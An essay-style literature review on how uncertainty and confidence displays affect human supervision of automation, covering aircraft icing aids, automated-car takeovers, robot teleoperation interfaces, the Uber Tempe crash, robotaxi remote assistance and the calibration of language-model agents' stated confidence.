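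Tatasciore and Loft (2024) report that people relied less on the automation when its confidence was low, but that the confidence information had no net effect on outcomes. This can happen if people reject some right advice along with the wrong advice. For example, if low-confidence advice is right half the time and people are right half the time without it, rejecting it changes which cases they get wrong but not how many. Tatasciore and Loft also found that making the automation more transparent led to more accurate use, faster correct decisions and lower perceived workload.

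Age can also affect how people use an aid. *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* describes an X-ray luggage-screening experiment with 45 young and 45 elderly adults, some of whom had an aid that caught 90% of the dangerous bags and raised a false alarm on 25% of the safe ones. The aid improved only the younger group's ability to tell the two apart, although both groups thought it equally reliable. No one saw a confidence report, but if older users already judge an aid correctly and still use it too little, a report that only corrects beliefs about reliability will not be enough.

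### Drivers who have to take over

A driver in an automated car may be reading when the car reaches something it cannot handle. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested whether it would help to show drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks while a simulated car drove itself, and some of them were shown the symbol. Each participant drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation.

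When the automation failed, drivers shown the symbol had a longer time to collision (the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it). They also showed signs of better situation awareness and knew more about when the automation could fail. They trusted the automation more and were more willing to accept it.

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used a continuous display, rather than an occasional symbol, to show 29 or 30 of their 59 Swedish drivers how well the car could drive itself in snow.

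In one simulator experiment, drivers who were shown the car's current confidence took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than drivers who weren't shown it.

Trust moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, and both teams regarded the change as an improvement. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the lower trust as better calibrated because the car was struggling in the snow. That is plausible, but a lower average alone does not show that drivers' trust rose and fell at the right times. The faster takeovers are better evidence that drivers used the display well.

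Looking away more may also have been sensible, because a driver who can count on a warning does not have to watch the road as closely. This is reliance in Meyer's sense. The danger is that she will also be looking away if the car fails while the display still shows high confidence.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, found a clearer drawback. Their display combined a stylised heartbeat with a number, and drivers did a visual search task while the simulated car drove. Drivers who saw the display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty, but their workload was significantly higher and the display interfered with the search task. Operators of the slalom robot and the health-bar robot also allocated control better, with a similar drawback.

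Part of this drawback may arise because a visual display interrupts someone who is already looking at something else. Pilots have the same problem, and Bragg and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 24 pilots tested vibration as a way to convey the onset, location and severity of icing, with promising results. A vibration that signalled falling confidence might likewise alert a driver who was reading, though the driver would still have to look up to find out what was wrong.

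### Skilled operators without real danger

The instructor pilots had a trained response to fall back on if they rejected the aid's diagnosis. Operators in the robot experiments mostly did not know what to do once they doubted the automation, and in the tunnel experiment novices' help did not reliably improve the robot's exploration. The benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found may therefore be smaller for pilots who have never practised recovering from a tailplane stall.

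Ice is also far more common in the simulator than in real flight. It was present in 16 of the 20 approaches in the 2001 experiment, so the pilots had good reason to expect it and to watch the display. A working pilot may fly for months without needing the aid, and may stop looking at its displayed confidence in that time. The driving experiments have the same weakness, because people who come to a laboratory to sit in an automated car probably expect it to do something wrong.

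People in a simulator can try the aid's advice and see what happens without getting hurt. On a real approach, the aircraft is close to the ground, and a pilot who starts with the wrong recovery may not have enough height left to reverse it, however quickly the confidence display changes. These experiments cannot show whether fear would make her more careful about following the aid or quicker to follow the first instruction she sees.

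The aid would also face conditions that its designers had not simulated. Bragg and colleagues trained their neural networks largely on simulated flights, and they found that atmospheric waves with crests 8 to 24 kilometres apart can reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does. A network that misclassified such a wave as ice could report high confidence in the wrong diagnosis, and the pilot would then have little reason to reverse her response.

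## User studies of displays that show sensing and position uncertainty

On a robot's map or camera picture, designers can draw uncertainty where it applies, so that operators can see what is uncertain. For example, they can draw an ellipse around the robot, a grey patch over an unexplored room, or a red border on the side of the screen where the radio signal is weaker. A confidence figure alone, such as 60% on a pilot's icing aid, doesn't give this information.

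### Ellipses and clouds of dots

A mobile robot estimates its position from its wheels, laser scanner and other sensors, and it also estimates how large the error may be. It stores the second estimate in a covariance matrix. On a flat floor, the matrix contains the variance of the error in the east-west direction (*a*), the variance in the north-south direction (*b*) and the covariance (*c*), which measures how far the two errors go together. The variances along the long and short axes of the ellipse are the two values of

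λ = (*a* + *b*)/2 ± √[((*a* − *b*)/2)² + *c*²]

Suppose the robot is in a corridor that runs north-east, both variances are 0.145 m², and the covariance is 0.105 m². Then λ is 0.145 ± 0.105, or 0.25 and 0.04 m². Their square roots are the standard deviations, 0.5 metres along the corridor and 0.2 metres across it. The robot is less sure of its position along the corridor because the walls look much the same along its length.

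If the errors follow a normal distribution, an ellipse that extends *k* standard deviations along each axis contains the robot's true position with probability

1 − exp(−*k*²/2)

For the ellipse to contain the true position 95% of the time, *k* has to be 2.45, so the ellipse extends 1.22 metres in each direction along the corridor and 0.49 metres to each side. With *k* = 1 it would contain the position only 39% of the time, and with *k* = 2, 86%. The operator therefore needs to know which value of *k* the display uses.

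A 95% ellipse should contain the robot's true position 95% of the time, provided the covariance matrix is right. If the real errors are twice as large as the software assumes, the figure drops to 53%. The ellipse refers to the robot's centre, not its whole body. A robot 0.7 metres wide driving at a doorway 0.9 metres wide at the end of the corridor has 0.1 metres to spare on each side. If it steers for the middle by its position estimate alone, it will hit the frame about 62% of the time.

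Some robots keep hundreds or thousands of guesses about their position and discard those that fit the laser scan badly. The interface can draw each remaining guess as a dot, which gives a particle cloud. In a building with two identical corridors, the cloud may split in two. An ellipse fitted to both halves would be centred between the corridors, where there are no guesses. An operator who sees two clouds knows that a room number in the camera picture could show which corridor the robot is in.

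### How people read an uncertain position

The closest evidence on how people read such shapes comes from maps like those on a phone. In *Where Are You?*, Hegarty, Friedman and colleagues showed nonexperts their supposed location as either a circle or a blob that faded towards the edge. With either shape, people assumed they were at the centre.

The centre of the shape is the best single guess, so focusing on it is a mistake only if the person ignores the rest. A robot operator who ignored the rest would drive towards a doorway as if the robot's position were known exactly.

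She could also make the opposite mistake and treat the edge of an ellipse as a hard boundary, with the robot certainly inside and equally likely to be anywhere in it. With a 95% ellipse, the robot actually has a 78% chance of being in the inner half of the area, a 17% chance of being in the outer half, and a 5% chance of being outside. She would then worry too much about obstacles near the edge and too little about a stairwell just beyond it.

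People handled uncertainty more sensibly when combining two estimates. In a study by Hegarty and colleagues, the most common strategy was to use both and give more weight to the more certain one. If the errors are independent, each estimate's weight should be proportional to one over its variance. For example, if a robot's wheels give a position with a standard deviation of 1 metre and its laser gives one with 0.5 metres, the laser should get 80% of the weight. But participants in *Interpreting Visualizations of Uncertainty on Smartphone Displays* reported relying mainly on two rules of thumb when they judged which of two phones had located a known point better.

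Drawing uncertainty may still be better than listing it as numbers. In Kirschenbaum et al. (2014), people performed a spatial task more accurately with spatial displays of uncertainty than with tables. The difference was significant only for non-experts, who came close to expert performance with the spatial displays, apparently because the task took less mental effort. An ellipse may therefore help a novice robot operator more than an experienced one, who can picture the error from the numbers.

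### Doubtful space and detection scores

A robot's map usually divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. The interface draws free cells white, occupied cells black and uncertain cells grey. A cell can be grey because the scanner has never covered it or because its readings conflict. A single shade of grey doesn't distinguish these cases, which would be useful because the operator might send the robot to look at an unscanned cell but use the camera instead where readings conflict. White cells can also be wrong, for example when a laser scans above an obstacle and marks the floor there as free.

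*An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) describes a test of such a map. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove a real Husky robot past low and partly hidden obstacles. The system also provides touch feedback. More than half of the participants had never driven a robot remotely before.

A detection program draws a box around each object it recognises in a camera image and may print a score beside it. Operators can easily mistake this score for a probability. In *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on an autonomous inspection system, the detector gave scores below 0.6 even to clearly visible, well-lit objects, so the researchers set the acceptance threshold at 0.12. Over three missions, the system found 14 of the 17 planted objects. An operator who ignored every score below 0.5 would have discarded many correct detections.

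The system also adds up repeated detections on a hazard map, so that several weak ones in the same place become visible. Adding them up is sound if the detector's errors are independent. For example, if a detection is three times as likely when an object is present as when it is not, three independent detections would multiply the odds that an object is there by 27, raising a 5% chance to 59%. But a detector that mistakes a pile of rubble for a person once may do so on every pass, and rubble did cause false alarms in one mission.

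A score for identifying an object may be a poor guide to how accurately the object has been located. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports drone tests in which the score was 0.76 at a distance of 7 metres in a city scene and 0.72 at 1 metre in a forest. The position estimate was off by at most 0.24 metres in the city scene but by 0.95 metres in the forest. An operator sending rescuers on foot would want to know about the larger error.

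A low score can also prompt the robot to look again. *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data* (2023) gives an example in which a drone's score for a possible victim rose from 19.5% to 90% after the software flew the drone closer. The operator then has fewer doubtful detections to check, although the extra flying takes time.

Gardony et al. used changing labels instead of a number to show a simulated detector's confidence. The labels appeared above the detector's box in a virtual-reality task where people decide whether an approaching soldier is friendly. They were modelled on hypothetical outcome plots, which display one possible outcome after another. If the detector gives a 70% probability that the soldier is an enemy, the label reads "enemy" about 70% of the time. The viewer doesn't need to interpret a percentage, but must watch long enough to see how often the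 label changes.

### Colouring the doubtful boxes

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, tested a display of position uncertainty on 120 people. Each person corrected the boxes a detector had drawn on 15 pictures from self-driving research, and none operated a robot. For half of the people, the border of each box ran from blue, where the detector's uncertainty about its position was low, to red, where it was high.

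The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, as a percentage of the area the two covered together. The detector alone scored 86.9%. People raised this to 88.3% without the colours and 89.0% with them. Average time per picture fell from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds with the colours, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. The two groups reported similar mental load.

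Without colours, people were less likely to edit a box the more uncertain its position was. They spent effort on boxes that were already well placed, perhaps because a slightly misplaced edge is easiest to see on a clear object. With colours, they edited uncertain boxes more often and certain ones less often. The colours gave no significant advantage on easy pictures.

de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, found that badly placed boxes had no significant effect on how accurately people counted objects or how far they trusted the system. False and missing boxes did affect both. The two results are compatible because a person who is counting needs only to see that something is there. In the damaged building, uncertainty about a box's position matters if the operator has to steer round the object, and much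 less if she is counting casualties.

Objects the detector misses are harder to flag, because they have no box whose border could be coloured. The inspection system in *SAFARI* found only half of the objects in its building scenario, where they stood out less from the background. The operator would need a different kind of display for missed objects, such as shading over parts of the scene where the detector performs badly.

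### A weakening radio link

Operators can lose a working robot because its radio link fails. Most interfaces show signal strength as bars or a percentage, but not which way to drive to improve it. In *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness*, Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) added a coloured border to the camera picture, with green marking the direction of stronger signal and red the direction of weaker signal.

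The robot predicted increases in signal strength by comparing readings from four directional antennas, one at each corner. In eight test drives, the software predicted 74% of the increases that occurred, and 82% of the increases it predicted took place.

Participants drove the robot by hand through a maze they could not see into and looked for symbols on the walls. The run ended after three minutes or when the link failed. The researchers analysed data from 20 people, ten who saw only the bars and ten who saw the bars and the border.

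| Average per person | Bars | Bars and border |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols found | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Driving time | 120.5 s | 167.8 s |
| Distance | 5.3 m | 8.8 m |
| Collisions | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mental effort (0 to 150) | 49 | 55 |
| People who lost the link | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The differences in symbols, time and distance were significant, but those in collisions, effort and lost links were not. The paper concludes that the border significantly reduced connection loss, but its test does not support this. The driving times suggest a narrower benefit, which is that people who lost the link lost it later with the border. If everyone else drove for the full three minutes, the six people who lost the link with bars did so after about 81 seconds on average, and the four who lost it with the border did so after about 150.

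People who had the border mostly searched the areas with good signal first. Once they had found several symbols, they tended to take more risks and drive the robot into the area with poor signal. Counting only lost links would not have revealed this use of the information, which is reasonable because losing the robot matters less when most of the search is done.

People with the border also rated their interface more usable, at 21.3 out of 28 compared with 10.4. Some of that gap may reflect how the runs went, since people whose runs had just ended with "SIGNAL LOST" on the screen may have been annoyed with the interface.

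### An unseen current

Brown, Farkhatdinov and Jenkin (2026), in *Cognitive and Behavioural Effects of Haptic Feedback for ROV Teleoperation*, used touch to warn operators of a water current they could not see. Eight novices steered an underwater vehicle four metres through a pool to a buoy, and in some runs a thruster pushed water across the vehicle's path. Each person did ten runs in each of three conditions. In the condition with feedback, the operator's touchpad vibrated to signal the current and its direction, and the touchpad's softness changed with the distance to the buoy.

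These operators moved faster when feedback alerted them to a hazard, averaging 0.39 metres a second in the current with feedback and 0.29 without it. Brown and colleagues take the higher speed as a sign of confidence. It doesn't seem to have been reckless, because their earlier analysis of the same experiment found that feedback made novices' positioning 28% more accurate.

However, people also drove slightly faster with the current and feedback than with neither (0.36 metres a second). A warning about a current should not make people faster than they are in still water, so the distance signal may account for some of the increase. The experiment had no condition with only one of the signals.

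The effect of the vibration feedback on workload reversed in the second round. In the current, participants rated their workload at 38.7 out of 100 without feedback and 29.3 with it in the first round, but 25.4 without and 33.0 with it in the second. Averaged over both rounds, the ratings were nearly equal, at 32.1 without feedback and 31.3 with it. By the second round, participants had learned where the current was, so the vibration may have become something extra to attend to. With only eight participants, the reversal could also be due to chance. In open water, where currents move, the vibration might stay useful for longer.

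### Slowing down, taking over or carrying on

The health-bar experiment is the third in which researchers made conditions worse for a remotely driven vehicle and gave operators a cue.

| Cue | Speed | Who drove | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured border for the radio link | Slightly faster, from average distance and time | Operator throughout | No significant difference |
| Touch feedback in a current | 33% faster | Operator throughout | Lower at first, higher after practice |
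| Health bar | Same completion time | Operator more often when health was low | Ratings the same, more errors on the second task |

On average, operators did not slow down in any of the three studies. The border and the touch feedback both indicated a direction, so people could steer away from the problem or correct for it. The health bar gave no direction, but participants could take over.

Differences between arenas could also have contributed to the health-bar result on who drove, because Ramesh and colleagues built two arenas and apparently used one for the runs with the bar and the other for the runs without it. The robot was unhealthy 62% of the time with the bar and 78% without it. This difference was not significant, and it could mean either that operators rescued the robot sooner with the bar or that the arena was easier. The paper is also inconsistent about the total share of manual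 driving. Its table gives 49% with the bar and 40% without, with a very small *p*-value, but its text reports no significant difference.

### Size, direction and cause

The radio experiment offers the clearest comparison of formats here. Both groups could see signal strength, so the benefit came from adding the direction. A single number is enough if the operator has only one possible response, such as taking the joystick, but an operator who has to choose a route needs to know where the problem is.

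Knowing the cause may help operators understand why to change modes, rather than decide when. Ramesh and colleagues asked their eight participants to rate three increasingly detailed versions of the health bar. For deciding when to change modes, half preferred the least detailed version. For understanding why to change, six rated each more detailed version at least as high as the one before it. These ratings are only preferences, since nobody drove with the three versions. Still, they suggest putting a simple signal on the main screen and keeping the explanation where the operator can find it.

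Three participants thought the bar's colours sometimes did not match the robot's state. Because the bar merges five signs of trouble, it could turn red for a reason that was not visible in the camera picture. The bar did not show the cause, so they could not tell this from a false alarm.

### Clutter and misplaced graphics

Every ellipse, border or label covers some of the scene or takes attention from it. In *ReachVox* (2025), a virtual-reality study of robot planning, the researchers dropped one overlay after a pilot with six people. The overlay previewed the space the robot arm would sweep through, which helped people judge safe positions but made the scene harder to see and the planning more demanding. A large ellipse or dense particle cloud could cause the same problems, and it would cover most of the map when the robot was least sure of its position.

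One remedy is to draw less on the display. The telepresence robot in *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) shows its suggested path only when the operator's steering differs from it by more than a set amount. For counting tasks, de Witte and colleagues found that a dot at the centre of each object worked better than a box, and that misplacing the dot mattered less. However, participants in the health-bar study wanted serious problems to be more noticeable, and suggested that the bar shake, blink or sound an alert when health was low.

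Augmented reality graphics can appear in the wrong place. *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality* (2021) tested a headset display that showed where a robot planned to grasp an object a person was holding out. Participants said they could adjust the object's position to allow for the robot's errors, but some found it distracting when the drawing didn't quite line up with the real object. An ellipse drawn on the floor through a headset could also be misplaced, and the operator might mistake the headset's error for the robot's.

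### Proposed displays and tested ones

Some papers propose a system without testing whether operators use it well. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, survey how robots and remote operators judge whether terrain is passable. They argue that a measure of passability should convey the robot's confidence and highlight likely disagreement with the operator, but they do not test a display. Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, automatically adjust how much control the robot has based on its health, and demonstrate this in simulation. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* reports an earlier experiment that gives some support to automatic switching. Performance on the main task was better when only the software could switch modes than when only the operator could.

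The three vehicle experiments in the table all recorded what operators did as well as what they preferred. Only the health-bar experiment offered an autonomous mode, so it is the only one of the three with data on takeovers. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues logged which boxes people corrected, which is also a kind of intervention. Their evidence is much stronger than the evidence from the eight people who used the health bar, but correcting a box on a still picture is easier than taking over a moving robot.

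Feng and colleagues propose measuring the share of displays that an operator interprets correctly, which would help to explain results like these. With an ellipse display, researchers could pause a run, ask the operator whether the robot might already be touching the wall, and compare her answer with the covariance matrix. If she then hit the doorway, the researchers could tell whether she had misread the ellipse or had understood the risk and driven on.

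## Evidence from robots and automated vehicles in use

Professional supervisors of automated vehicles face real danger and long stretches without a failure, both of which simulator studies lack. Some also share responsibility for thousands of vehicles. Records of their work can show how attentive they stay and how heavy their workload is under these conditions.

The records can't show what effect a confidence display had, because there is no comparison of the same vehicle in the same emergency with and without one. Accident investigators start from crashes, so they rarely describe the times when an operator took over and no crash followed, and companies choose which of their own figures to publish.

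### What the software detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

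| Seconds before impact | What the software made of the woman | Signal to the operator | Where the operator looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None | Down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then a vehicle and an unknown object by turns | None | Down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None | Down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the path | None | Down |
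| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the path: an emergency | None | Down, then at the road |
| 0.2 | Still in the path | A sound | At the road |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving. Uber had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

Once the software recognised an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second and gave no alert. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the company relied on the operator to notice the hazard and act.

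Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g. At that rate, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software identified the emergency, would have just stopped the car in time. The NTSB gives an earlier deadline of about 2.1 seconds, but that is how long the car needed to stop. Braking could start later than that because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. The software therefore identified the emergency at roughly the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash, and the sound came a second later.

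### What the operator saw

A tablet in the middle of the dashboard displayed the route and the car's movement. The NTSB's description of the tablet mentions no display of confidence or uncertainty. The crash therefore shows what happened when the operator was not told that the software was having difficulty classifying an object, rather than what happens when an operator ignores such a warning.

She probably would not have seen a visual display anyway. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

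An audible cue might have gotten the operator's attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Allowing the same three seconds, plus 1.2 seconds for braking, the cue would have had to sound at least 4.2 seconds before impact. By then, the software had already changed the object's label twice, but it still placed the object outside the car's path. The label changes alone would therefore have had to trigger the cue.

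The NTSB does not report how often labels changed for objects that turned out to be harmless. If parked cars and bushes caused the same changes every few minutes, nearly all cues based on these changes would have been false alarms. The operator's one response to an earlier alert is also weak evidence of how fast she would have reacted to a cue about an unclear object.

An operator watching the road would not have needed a cue. The NTSB estimates that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. In a test four days later, under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

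### Long exposure and automation complacency

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision contributed. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, far more exposure than any participant had in the simulator studies. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

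Other operators used phones too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It checked the videos from inside the cars infrequently, so the true number may have been higher.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, partly because the tablet had made recording simpler. A laboratory study of the tablet might have shown that it reduced workload, but would not have captured Uber's decision to remove the colleague who could have noticed the driver looking at her phone. Companies might make a similar decision after installing a good confidence display.

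After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. Like the adaptive cues in the drone experiment, the chime responds to the operator's behaviour, so it can work even when the car fails to recognise a hazard.

Uber also removed the braking delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. None of the changes NTSB describes is a confidence display. Because Uber made the changes at about the same time and also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, nobody could tell from later road results how much each change helped.

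### Robotaxis that request help

Most companies that run driverless taxis do not let remote staff steer them. Instead, the car sends a request when its software encounters an ambiguous situation, and a remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described these arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each assistant answers a request, usually within seconds, and then waits in a pool for the next one instead of watching the cars continuously.

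A car's request for assistance resembles a degradation cue but is harder to interpret. According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. The assistant therefore can't infer from a request that the car is likely to fail.

Other companies give their assistants more context. In Motional's letter, the car stops and sends the assistant a summary of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. At Zoox, assistants see what the car's sensors detect and what the car plans to do. Waymo, Motional and Zoox do not say in their letters whether assistants also see a confidence figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether such figures affect the assistants' answers.

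The most useful data are also missing. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help and how often the answer changes the car's plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, which is reasonable if many requests are precautionary. But the share of wrong answers and the longest waits would be strong evidence of whether remote assistance works.

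### A good question and a wrong answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

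Markey's office believes the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars will reject dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan, Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its US centres, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

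The preliminary findings do not include how confident the car was or how its software weighed the answer. Suppose the car had estimated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active would still be about 17%. Following the answer would usually be correct, but a company could reasonably decide that a 17% chance of driving past children is too high, and have the car wait or ask a second assistant. Seeing the 80% estimate might have prompted the first assistant to look at the picture again.

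Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a remote assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. By that argument, companies should measure the accuracy of assistants' answers as carefully as they measure the software's accuracy, even though the assistants don't steer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

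Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many lights out, the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

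Waymo does not say how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited or how many blocked the road, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings. It also does not say how confident the cars were when they requested confirmation, or whether the assistants could see which cars were least confident.

A car that waits for an answer can still do harm, even though it is unlikely to hit anything. During the San Francisco outage, police were directing traffic at some junctions, and city officials had urged people to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to require proof that the cars could also handle an earthquake.

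### How sensible requests overload the people who answer them

When one car waits briefly for confirmation at a dark junction, the precaution causes little delay, but problems start when hundreds of cars do this at once. Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 40 remote assistants, who each take half a minute to answer a request. Together, the assistants can answer 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for half an hour between requests, so about 26 requests arrive each minute and an assistant is nearly always free.

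During a power cut, each car might drive for only two and a half minutes before it sends another request. With instant attention, the fleet would send about 267 requests a minute, more than three times what the assistants can handle. The queue does not grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles at an average wait of roughly

*N* × *t*/*c* − *d* − *t*

where *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of assistants, *t* the time an answer takes and *d* the driving time between requests. Here the wait is 800 × 0.5/40 − 2.5 − 0.5, or 7 minutes, and at any moment 560 of the 800 cars are waiting. The table shows what the company could change.

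| Change | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | 560 |
| Answers take half as long | 2.25 minutes | 360 |
| Twice as many assistants | 2 minutes | 320 |
| Half the cars leave the road | 2 minutes | 160 |
| Cars request help a quarter as often | Seconds | About 10 |

Doubling the staff still leaves 320 cars waiting, whereas reducing the number of requests almost clears the queue. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why a company with more than enough staff at its remote centre for ordinary days can still have cars stop all over a city.

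In the takeover rule, the burden of requesting help depends on how many other cars are requesting it. A request delays the car by half a minute on a quiet day and by seven and a half minutes in the power cut, and it also delays the cars behind it in the queue. A confidence threshold that suits the quiet day will therefore trigger too many requests in the power cut. A fleet could lower the threshold as the queue grows, or let assistants deal first with the cars that have the lowest confidence and those blocking a road.

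Zoox's letter describes a different safeguard. The company monitors its assistants' workload and, when it gets too high, can call in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer taxis available. This should work if demand builds slowly, but it may not be enough in a sudden power cut, when assistants still have to answer requests from cars already on the road, which may have passengers inside.

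Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This makes sense because the requests had a common cause. Once someone has established that the power is out across a district, hundreds of cars no longer need to send requests about each traffic light. But it also removes a check at junctions that differ from the rest, such as one where a police officer is waving traffic through. The cars would still need to detect these exceptions and send a request.

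## What the robot studies imply for language-model agents that state their uncertainty

A language-model agent can also work alone for long stretches before a person decides whether to accept the result. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. An agent is a language model with tools for actions such as searching the web, editing files and running programs. Its operator is the person who gives it a task and can stop it, correct it or reject its work.

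Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to repair a login page, and it returns a patch with the comment "I'm 90% sure this fixes the problem." Researchers call this kind of confidence report verbalized uncertainty because the model states it in words or numbers. The operator can accept the patch, check it or write her own, and the takeover rule applies as in the dusty corridor.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

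Asking for a number or a phrase works with any model, including those that outsiders can use only through a company's servers.

Software with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate confidence instead. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the probability of each option, A, B, C and D, being the next token and scales the four values to add up to one. If they are 0.42, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07, the model's confidence in A is 0.42/0.70, or 60%. For a short answer, the software can ask the model whether its answer is true and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false".

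The software can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers name the same city, confidence is 70%. This takes 20 times as much computing, and all the answers may contain the same mistake.

Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give quite different results. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, cite evidence that training a model on human ratings of its answers distorts those probabilities.

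### Calibration on single questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others were almost impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

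Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by the one person who took the test. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated, so an operator can't assume an upgrade will improve the confidence reports.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The best recent models can therefore give useful confidence reports on short questions, at least of these four types.

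### Agents that predict their own success

An agent's success depends on a long chain of steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that the agent's tools and surroundings add sources of uncertainty and that the number of steps makes failures harder to trace. It proposes calculating confidence from the whole run, including how the model's token probabilities change from step to step.

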